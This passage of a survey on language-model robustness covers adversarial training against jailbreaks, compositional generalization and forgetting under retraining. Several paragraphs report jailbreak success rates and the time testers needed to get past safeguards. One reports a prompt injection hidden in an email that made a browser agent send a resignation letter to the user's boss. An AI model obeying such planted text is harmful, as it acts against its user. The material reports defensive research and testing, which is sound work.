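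The results for chatbots are similar. *Closing the Distribution Gap* compares defences for Llama 3 8B on 100 kinds of harmful request. The table gives success rates for four established attacks and a newer one, in which another language model writes varied, natural-sounding requests. In the last column, a request counts as successful if any of the five attacks worked.

| Training | Four established attacks | Newer attack | Any attack |
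|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 30–99% | 98% | 100% |
| Shifted token vectors | 0–13% | 88% | 88% |
| Shifted internal activations | 0–15% | 94% | 94% |
| Shifted vectors and edited text | 1–4% | 77% | 77% |
| Varied requests | 4–88% | 23% | 88% |
| Varied requests and shifted vectors | 0–8% | 32% | 36% |

If tested only against the four established attacks, the three earlier defences would have looked almost complete. Adding varied requests to the training helped a great deal, but the model that wrote them also wrote the requests for the newer attack. The fall from 98% to 32% is therefore evidence of protection against new requests of a familiar kind, but not against kinds of attack not yet invented. With the best defence, Llama also answered fewer harmless questions, down from 66% to 46% on a test of excessive caution.

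Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of unfamiliar attacks in *CHASE*. They trained one model to rewrite harmful requests, without showing it any known attacks, and then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the successful rewrites. Across five other families of attack, this lowered an average score for harmful answers by 43.2%. The reduction was only 20% to 28% for an attack that adapts to the model's refusals. On one of two test sets, harmful answers to translated requests became somewhat more common, although their average score remained low, at 0.115 out of 1.

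This is good evidence that protection can carry over to new kinds of attack, but more than half of the original harm score remained. The model refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but its score on a general conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Markasserithodi and colleagues designed the method as a repeating loop, but they report results here from only one cycle, which cannot show whether further rounds would keep helping.

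Even direct training can leave a model weak against particular attacks. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) reports that five classifiers became much more robust while losing 1% to 2% in ordinary accuracy. One of them, MARBERT, improved by 48.4% against paraphrases. But attacks that altered diacritics (the small marks added to letters) or the text's visual appearance still lowered accuracy sharply.

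### Imitating human attackers

Imitating human attacks can make automated attacks more useful. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a text generator on the human attacks from the first round of Adversarial NLI. They added its examples to BERT's training data and tested BERT on human attacks from all three rounds. The generator was about as capable as BERT at the task, so BERT was not simply learning from a stronger model.

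They tried two ways of imitating people. Direct imitation trains the generator to take a passage and a label and write a sentence like the human ones. Guided imitation adds a small classifier that steers each word towards the intended label. The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on the first round's human attacks plus different kinds of generated data.

| Added data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
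|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Word substitutions (TextFooler) | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Word substitutions (BERT-Attack) | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Guided imitation of ordinary examples | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Guided imitation of human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Different generators produced the best results on the two later rounds, 43.4% and 40.2%, but each improved accuracy on both rounds. Word substitutions lowered accuracy on the first two rounds and raised it by one or two points on the third. Imitating ordinary examples helped much less than imitating human attacks, so the attacks evidently contained something useful that ordinary sentences lacked.

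The improvement was still modest. BERT's accuracy on the later rounds rose from no better than chance (33%) to about 6 to 10 points above it, while its accuracy on its original tasks, SNLI and MultiNLI, fell. The method also needed enough human attacks to copy. With about 1,000, direct imitation still raised accuracy on the later rounds to around 36%, but with 100 or 200 it didn't help.

It is not clear why imitation worked. Direct imitation helped much more than TextFooler, even though fewer of its examples had the right label. When the researchers checked 100 examples from each source, the label was right for 39% of the direct imitations, 51% of TextFooler's examples and 78% of the guided imitations. How often an attack fooled the model also predicted its value for training poorly, since TextFooler's examples fooled it most often.

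"Unseen" here means BERT had not trained on the later rounds. People had written those rounds years earlier to fool other models, and Sinha and colleagues did not ask people to attack the improved BERT. So its higher accuracy does not show how much harder it would be for someone to find a new failure.

### The cost of finding the next failure

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured that difficulty directly, mostly with human attackers. One model continued short stories, and a classifier was meant to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier would miss. The researchers trained the classifier first on examples that people had written unaided, then on automatic paraphrases of those examples, and finally on examples that people had found using a tool that suggested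 wording changes.

After all three stages, finding a failure with the tool took an average of 26 minutes, up from 13. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes, although the 44-minute estimate is less certain (95% confidence interval 31 to 67 minutes). To make the comparison fair, Ziegler and colleagues kept the training set the same size at every stage by removing ordinary examples as they added adversarial ones.

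An ordinary test could not have detected this improvement. Of 100,033 story excerpts not written to fool the classifier, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed two or three of these at every stage. Its threshold was so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. Measuring a very low failure rate by random sampling takes many examples. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. For a researcher to be 95% confident that $p$ is below one in a million, the classifier would have to catch every injury in about three million examples that contain one.

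Doubling the time it takes to find a failure does not remove the failures. If an attacker has the same chance of success every minute and needs $m$ minutes on average, the probability of success within $t$ minutes is

$$1-e^{-t/m}$$

When $m$ rises from 13 to 26, the chance of finding a failure in five minutes falls from 32% to 17%, which would stop many casual attackers. But the chance of finding one within an hour falls only from 99% to 90%. Under the same assumption, 100 people working for an hour would find about 230 failures instead of 460. That improvement may be worthwhile for a spam filter, but it is much less reassuring if a single failure could be catastrophic, the situation that interested Ziegler and colleagues.

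The time it takes to find an example that fools the classifier also depends on who is searching. Contractors' later examples tended to be borderline cases, such as an indirect hint that a character had died earlier. The researchers used different strategies and could still find examples with more obvious injuries. Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so the remaining failures were probably old weaknesses that training had missed.

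For automated attacks, researchers can count edits instead of minutes. Tamber and colleagues tested a retriever, which finds relevant passages in a large collection. An automated search could make up to 512 changes to an irrelevant passage to try to move it to the top of the results. One kind of search succeeded 100% of the time before and after combined adversarial training, but the average number of changes it needed rose from 16.2 to 24.2. A test that allowed only 20 changes could have made the retriever look partly immune. In a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, the same kind of training lowered the success rate from 95% to 65%. The attacks that failed within the limit might still succeed with a longer search.

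Attacks on current chatbots also take more effort than before but still succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get around the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. Testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. These safeguards can include separate filters as well as adversarial training, so the figures do not show how much retraining contributed.

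OpenAI repeatedly applies adversarial training to its browser agent, a model that reads web pages and acts on a user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for text that can hijack the agent. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that succeed. One such attack, hidden in an email, made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI expects this process to make attacks more difficult and costly but says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI does not report how much longer an attack takes after each round.

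Making a model harder to break on one topic may not make it harder to break on others. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* describes a model that took testers about five hours to break on a narrow category of biological misuse, where the developer had concentrated its defences. Breaking the same model on other harmful topics took about ten minutes.

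## Training models to recombine what they know

Retraining on failures mostly protects a model against similar failures, and there are too many new combinations to collect them all. A thousand familiar parts form a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples. Several groups have looked for ways to teach models a method of combining parts that they could apply to combinations they have never seen.

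### Recombining the training data

A program can recombine existing training examples into new ones. Suppose a training set contains the SCAN commands "run", "run twice" and "jump". Since "run" and "jump" can both stand alone, the program treats them as if they were interchangeable and adds "jump twice" to the training set, with the answer JUMP JUMP. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, several methods of this general kind have raised scores on tests of compositional generalization.

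A program that makes new training sentences by swapping words that appear in the same context can guess wrong about which words are interchangeable. "Emma ate" and "Emma slept" are both good sentences, but replacing "ate" with "slept" in "Emma ate the cake" produces nonsense. Even when the guess is right, the program has done the recombining, and the model may have learned only a longer list of combinations. Training a model on single changes to a sentence and testing it on two changes at once is a more informative test of whether the model can recombine what it knows.

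Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, did this for natural language inference. Their program used a hand-written grammar of English to alter sentences from SNLI and MultiNLI. It could change the tense, make a sentence passive, add "may", or form a cleft, which turns "Alice is driving a car" into "It is Alice who is driving a car". They added examples with one type of change to RoBERTa's training data, then tested the model on examples that combined a change of tense with a passive or a cleft.

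In these tests, one sentence of each pair was about the future and the other about the past. When both sentences were passive, accuracy on altered MultiNLI pairs rose from 7% to 95% for one order of the tenses and from 33% to 98% for the other. With clefts, it rose from 6% to 76% and from 34% to 88%. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs stayed at 90%.

The gains are large, but the test required very little combining. Passives and clefts don't change the label, and the program labelled pairs with mismatched tenses "neutral" because events at different times seldom affect each other. A model could therefore get everything right by answering "neutral" whenever the tenses differ. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RoBERTa may have learned this trick. In their own check, three experts agreed with only 76% of the labels that the program had changed, because "Alice died", for example, contradicts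 "Alice will be eating". RoBERTa agreed with the program on over 99% of the pairs in which only the tenses had changed, so it had probably learned the program's rule.

### Practising on words whose meanings change

Another approach is meta-learning, in which a model practises on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Lake and Baroni used it in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) to answer a famous 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and argued that nothing about neural networks explains why these abilities should occur together.

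Lake and Baroni trained a small Transformer, with 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 tasks that they call episodes. Each episode has its own miniature language, in which some words stand for coloured circles and others rearrange the circles. In the language that they kept for testing, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. The other words work as follows:

- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
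- "Blicket" puts one colour between two copies of another, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

A model that has worked out these rules can interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug" as blue, green, red, green.

The model receives a set of worked examples $S$ and a new instruction $x$ together, as a single input, and has to produce the answer $y$. Training lowers the average over all episodes of

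$$-\ln p_\theta(y\mid S,x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In ordinary training on one fixed language, $S$ is missing, so the model has to store the meanings of the words in its weights. Here that would not help, because "dax" may be blue in the next episode. The model has to learn how to read a word's meaning off the examples and use it in a new instruction. After training, the weights no longer change.

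Twenty-five people learned the test language from 14 examples and then answered ten new instructions. They were right 80.7% of the time, and the model was right 82.4% of the time when it sampled answers in proportion to their probability. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the model 77.8%.

These figures are close partly because Lake and Baroni matched the error rate in the training data to the human error rate. For 20% of the training instructions, they replaced the correct answer with one that imitated typical human mistakes. The best of ten trained models got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer, which is a better sign of ability.

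They also applied the method to SCAN and COGS by shuffling word meanings between episodes, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one and RUN in another. The error rate on SCAN's "jump" test was 0.2%, compared with 99.3% for the same kind of network without meta-learning. On the 18 lexical gaps in COGS it was 0.9%, compared with 6.1%. But the model got every example wrong on SCAN's length test and on the three structural gaps in COGS. Shuffling gives a model practice with new words in familiar places, but not with longer answers or new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the instruction itself is new.

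Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, object that many of the episodes were less new than they seemed. Apart from the names of words and colours, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a set of rules that had already occurred in training. This objection does not affect the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni kept the rules of the language used in that test out of the training episodes. Woydt and colleagues also found that the model did badly on a few validation episodes. On the worst, it scored 41% and confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times".

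The model was unreliable even in the language used with people. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, wrote 100 new instructions in it and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The model got 51 of the instructions right every time and 25 wrong every time. On one instruction they studied in detail, its accuracy was 62% when the colour missing from the combined examples was green and 16% when it was yellow, although the colours are interchangeable under the rules.

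They then changed the number of repetitions that "fep" stands for. The training rules had produced between two and eight circles, and the model could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. When they trained a new model without any rules that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn such rules either. Nobody gave these new tests to people, but someone who can learn "repeat eight times" can very probably learn "repeat nine times" too. The method evidently teaches a model to recombine words under rules like those it has practised. This is a large improvement on what ordinary training achieved with "jump", but it still falls far short of what people can do.

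### Rewarding whole answers

Lake and Baroni's model still learned by imitating given answers one token at a time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works the same way and gives a model credit for each correct token even if the whole answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead rewards complete answers that the model has written itself.

Fu and Liu compared the two approaches in 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They first used SFT to give each model a reasonable starting point, because RL alone was unstable. In the RL stage, the model wrote eight answers to each training input, and a program scored them in one of two ways. The binary reward is 1 if the answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The composite reward gives partial credit:

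$$R=0.1\,R_{\text{prim}}+0.2\,R_{\text{comp}}$$

$R_{\text{prim}}$ is the share of the required actions that occur anywhere in the answer. $R_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of positions that match after replacing each distinct action with a placeholder. For "jump twice and turn left", the correct pattern is $x_1\,x_1\,x_2$. The table gives the rewards for four possible answers.

| Answer | Binary reward | $R_{\text{prim}}$ | $R_{\text{comp}}$ | Composite reward |
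|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUMP JUMP LTURN (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| WALK WALK LTURN | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| JUMP LTURN | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| LTURN LTURN JUMP | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

The last answer gets the same composite reward as the correct one, because neither part of the formula depends on which action goes where.

The next step is to compare each answer with the others in its group. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the eight rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

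$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose two of the eight answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then $\mu=0.25$ and $\sigma\approx0.43$, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point. The method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.

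If all eight answers are wrong, their binary rewards are equal, so comparing them provides no training signal. For an input that the model gets right 1% of the time, this happens in $0.99^8\approx92\%$ of groups. The composite reward can still rank wrong answers, which helps on hard inputs, but the ranking may favour the wrong qualities.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the held-out combinations, averaged over three runs. The CFQ figure is also averaged over three ways of dividing the data.

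| Test | Llama, SFT | Llama, binary | Llama, composite | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, binary | Qwen, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| CFQ | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

RL helped in every case, usually by one to three points. The gains on SCAN's length test were larger, but both models still got more than three quarters of the longer answers wrong, and their accuracy fell further as the answers got longer. Park, Kaur and Arora point out in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often conflate RL's effect on composition with its effect on length. Here, RL had only a small effect on new combinations of similar length.

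Fu and Liu then let each model try several times and counted an input as solved if any try was right. On SCAN's length test, the score after SFT rose from 11.0% with one try to 23.8% with ten. After RL with the composite reward, it rose only from 23.9% to 24.4%. The pattern was the same on one of the CFQ tests, where the extra tries raised the score from 77.9% to 83.3% after SFT, but only from 83.4% to 83.6% after RL.

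If a model answers an input correctly with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose RL raises $p$ from 20% to 90%. The score with one try rises by 70 points, while the score with ten tries rises only from 89% to nearly 100%. If $p$ is zero, extra tries do not help, and RL has no right answer to reinforce. Nearly equal ten-try scores before and after RL therefore suggest that RL mostly re-ranked answers the model could already produce.

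Re-ranking is useful to anyone who wants a single answer. Fu and Liu found that the SFT models' wrong answers contained more fragments common in the training data, so RL may have made the models less likely to copy familiar patterns. But RL hardly increased the number of inputs they could solve at all.

### Whether RL can create new combinations

In ten tries, an answer the model never gives usually looks the same as one it gives once in a thousand tries. The tests also matter. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RL can teach a model new skills when a task requires it to combine old ones. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, taught a model each function separately, and then used RL to train it on problems that apply one function to the result of another.

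The model learned to solve combinations that were absent from its training, including combinations of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task in which the model had learned only the individual operations. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these gains. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them either. They think earlier studies found only re-ranking because those studies used tasks on which the model already did well when given many tries. With ten tries, Fu and Liu's SFT model reached 83% on their CFQ test but only 24% on their SCAN length test, so that description fits the CFQ test better.

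A model that someone else pretrained may already have seen similar combinations. To rule this out, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small Transformer from scratch on a puzzle with known rules. Each rule replaces a short string with a single letter. For example, "ae" may become "c", and "bc" may become "a". The model learned these steps one at a time during pretraining. RL then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a given letter.

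The model could write only 256 tokens per problem, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. It could still solve them by merging steps, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 tries. Merged steps were rare at first but became more common than single ones, and the model reused the same merged steps on many problems.

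A run of 1,024 failures does not prove that the pretrained model could not find the solutions, because it is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. RL can make a very unlikely solution common without the model first having to produce it in full. Suppose that a hard problem needs three merged steps and the model takes each one with a probability of 1%. It will find the solution about once in a million tries. If practice on easier problems, which need only one merged step each, raises that probability to 50%, the success rate on the hard problem becomes 12.5%. RL has then re-ranked individual steps, and the model now often produces a solution that it practically never produced before. Abdulsalam and colleagues included many easier problems in the RL stage, which would have allowed this.

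Imitating the model's own successful answers worked less well. It helped quickly and then stopped helping, because the successful answers also contained invalid steps, which the model copied. GRPO can discourage such steps by comparing successes with failures. If a step occurs in $k^+$ of the $n$ right answers in a group of $G$, and in $k^-$ of the wrong ones, the advantages of the answers that contain it add up to a positive multiple of

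$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

In the earlier group of eight, an invalid step might occur in one of the two right answers and five of the six wrong ones. The difference between those fractions is $1/2-5/6=-1/3$, so training makes the step less likely. Imitating only the right answers would have made it more likely.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained a larger pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logical circuits. They used SFT to teach it to remove one component at a time, and they limited the length of its answers. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 tries, while the SFT model rarely solved any in 1,024. The RL-trained model also simplified "X or (either Y or Y but not both)" to "X" in seven of nine circuits, although no demonstration had included this shortcut and no training problem had required it.

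RL did not reliably produce merged steps when the small Transformer had mostly seen isolated replacements during pretraining. It produced them more reliably when pretraining included chains of consecutive replacements, even when the total number of replacements was about the same.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a clearer limit. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B to solve arithmetic puzzles either forwards, by applying the operations in order, or backwards, by undoing them. Forward reasoning suits problems that ask for the result, while backward reasoning suits those that give the result and ask for the starting number. They used problems with two to five operations for SFT and six to nine for RL.

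Models that had learned only forward reasoning levelled off at about 60%, and those that had learned only backward reasoning at about 50%. A model that had seen both strategies, assigned to problems at random, rose to at least 95% as RL taught it which to use for each problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw RL produce a new strategy. This is compatible with the merged steps in the other study, because a merged step is a short cut through steps the model already takes, and RL can reward it as soon as it appears. A model that always works forwards has no partial successes that could lead it to work backwards.

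A model that has all the skills a task requires may still need training in using them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two training sets built from operations on lists, trees and other ways of storing data. One contained single operations, such as inserting the number 4 into a list. The other contained sequences in which each operation acted on the result of the previous one. Training on sequences usually improved performance on both kinds of task, but training on single operations helped little with sequences.

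The two groups of models trained for the same number of steps, so the models trained on sequences also performed more operations. That difference cannot explain the results of the most demanding test, in which the model had to carry out several branches of a calculation and merge their results. All the models were nearly perfect at the single operations in that test, but RL on those operations still left accuracy close to zero on longer full problems. RL on full problems did much better. He and colleagues also compared RL with SFT on worked solutions. SFT did well on problems of the lengths used in training, but its accuracy fell much more sharply than RL's on longer ones.

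### Splitting a task into familiar pieces

If a program can turn a long or unusual task into short, ordinary ones, a model may not need to generalize to the original task. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) study this idea in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. A harness is the software that selects what text a model sees and carries out its requests to use tools. Many harnesses give the model the full history of the task at each step, so its input becomes longer and less like anything in its training.

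The harness that worked best, called a Recursive Language Model, keeps the full text outside the model. A main model receives the question and small extracts from the text. It writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a separate call of a language model, and combines the replies. For example, to count how many of 10,000 questions ask about a place, the main model can write a loop that sends 50 questions at a time to be labelled and adds up the results. With 80,000 questions, the same loop makes eight times as many calls, but each call still receives 50 questions.

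Zhang and colleagues call such inputs "locally in-distribution". They use the term loosely for any input a model can handle reliably, whether or not the model saw a similar one in training. That makes the idea somewhat circular as an explanation of success, so they also checked it in two ways. On a labelling task, the separate calls were about as accurate in long problems as in short ones. The main model's steps on long problems also closely resembled those in its successful training runs.

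Using RL, they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, the training texts had at most 64,000 tokens and the test texts had 2 to 4 million. With the recursive harness, scores on the long versions rose roughly in step with those on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the short versions but improved less on the long ones. The harness also helped the model transfer what it had learned between subjects, for example from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar maths problems.

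RL trained only the main model, so it learned how to divide up a task and when to make a separate model call. Reading or judging each piece relied on abilities the model already had. The software handled the rest by storing the text, running the loops exactly and giving each call a fresh context. For tasks that code alone could solve, such as following links in a graph, a simpler harness without separate model calls also generalized well.

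Splitting a task keeps each call easy, but small errors still add up over many calls if every call has to be right. They matter much less if the result is a count that can be slightly off. Splitting also only works for tasks that divide into pieces a model can judge separately.

The benefits were smaller when the new tasks did not resemble the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested two models on eight other collections of long problems. The table gives the models' average scores.

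| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Recursive harness, RL on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Recursive harness, RL on tailored tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Recursive harness, SFT on tailored tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

The harness made the weaker model perform worse, and RL restored its original performance. The weaker model learned to pass less work to separate calls, which suited some of the short tasks but not tasks that require careful reading. The stronger model used the harness well from the beginning and gained only 2.4 points from RL on short tasks.

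For the tailored tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 looked at separate examples of each type of test problem, worked out a way to divide it up, and invented easier problems that needed the same method. The SFT examples came from runs in which the model received that method as a hint. The gain of 12.4 points shows that a way of splitting tasks can be taught with unrelated content. It is weaker evidence that the trained model can find a suitable method for an unfamiliar task, because a stronger model found most of the methods and had information about the types of problem in the test.

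In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues chained four tasks so that solving each one unlocked the next. The trained 27-billion-parameter model solved the chosen tasks 97.5% of the time individually, so it should have completed about 90% of the chains if each task stayed as easy. It completed only 55.2%, usually by working through the tasks in one long session. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole harness lowered this to 47.2%. After SFT on examples of handing tasks over, the model completed 77.5%. The same examples lowered the untrained Qwen3.8-27B's score from 19.3% to 9.9%, so they helped only the model that had already learned to solve the tasks.

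## What retraining can damage

Retraining can weaken some of a model's old skills. After inoculation with a few hundred examples, scores on the original test sometimes fell by several points. In catastrophic forgetting, a model can lose most of an ability.

### One set of weights, many skills

Suppose a model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both equal to 1. On an old task it outputs $w_1+w_2$, and the right answer is 2. On a new task it outputs $w_1$, and the right answer is 3. Training on the new task alone raises $w_1$ to 3, which changes the model's output on the old task to 4. Lowering $w_2$ to −1 would make both outputs right, but the training leaves $w_2$ at 1 because $w_2$ has no effect on the output for the new task.

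In a model with billions of weights, the gradient $g$ of a task's loss lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. A small training step on the new task moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ sets the step's size. The loss on the old task then changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\;g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the dot product of the new task's gradient and the old task's gradient, $g_{\text{old}}$, is negative, a training step that improves performance on the new task worsens it on the old one. Ordinary fine-tuning never calculates $g_{\text{old}}$, so it cannot avoid such steps.

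One remedy, replay, mixes old examples into the new training data. In the tiny model, training on both tasks gives $w_1=3$ and $w_2=-1$, which is right for both. But replay protects only the skills that someone thought to include, as the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues showed when RoBERTa did worse on other collections.

A second remedy is to penalise changes to the weights. If the tiny model is trained to minimise its squared error on the new task plus the squared change in each weight, training stops at $w_1=2$. The new answer is then 2 instead of the correct 3, and the old answer is 3 instead of the correct 2. The penalty has halved both the improvement on the new task and the damage to the old one. More refined versions put the largest penalties on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

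A third remedy, called LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, $B$ might be 1,000 by 8 and $A$ 8 by 1,000. Training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Removing $BA$ restores the original model exactly, but while $BA$ is in place, it affects every input, including those from old tasks. Earlier work found that LoRA forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning but also learns less.

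### Measuring how far a model has moved

Two studies from 2025 asked whether the choice between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) also affects forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain the difference using KL divergence, which measures how much a model's answer probabilities have changed. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the retrained model's, the divergence is

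$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

It is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives one of them 80% of the time and the other 20%. If retraining changes these shares to 60% and 40%, the divergence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}\approx0.09$$

If retraining changes the two answers' shares to 2% and 98%, the divergence is about 2.63. The model is always right in all three cases. RL rewards both answers equally, so the reward doesn't favor changing their shares. SFT on data that always gives the second answer pushes the model towards the larger divergence without improving its accuracy.

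Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they trained many models with SFT and RL, varying settings such as the learning rate, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old skills. They measured the language model's old skills with six standard tests, which covered areas including common sense, general knowledge and programming. Scores on these tests hardly changed as the model improved at the new task with RL, but fell substantially with SFT, most of all after training on maths.

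To look for the cause, the researchers trained a three-layer network, small enough to train hundreds of times, to sort pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so the network could be right in many ways. When they plotted the loss of accuracy on clothing against the KL divergence on digits, the results from every method fell along a single curve. That curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, a similar curve accounted for 71%.

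This prediction is useful because it needs no data from old tasks. A developer can measure the divergence on the new task's questions and stop training when it gets too large.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the idea by choosing digit labels for SFT that allowed full accuracy with as little change to the network as possible. The network forgot less after SFT on these labels than after RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on which answers a model learns to give than on the training algorithm.

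### Why learning from its own answers helps

RL trains a model on answers it has just produced, known as on-policy data. GRPO, the RL method both studies used, also makes wrong answers less likely, which SFT does not. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Method | Trains on the current model's answers | Learns from wrong answers | Old skills |
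|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Better preserved |
| Reinforce with rewards of 1 and 0 | Yes | No | Better preserved |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Worse preserved |
| SFT | No | No | Worse preserved |

The results suggest that on-policy data reduces forgetting, and there is a possible mathematical reason. Suppose we sample many answers from a model and keep only the right ones. If the model was right with probability $p$, each right answer's share rises from $\pi(y)$ to $\pi(y)/p$, and the right answers stay in the same proportions to one another. Of all the distributions that contain only right answers, this one is closest to the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a simple right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest such solution under certain conditions, though real networks do not satisfy them exactly. The proof also measures divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$,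 which predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, first released in October 2025, using larger models and different tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on one of three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on harder maths and on two collections of safety questions. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is a simpler RL method that does not compare answers within a group.

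| Model and new task | SFT: gain / loss | REINFORCE: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
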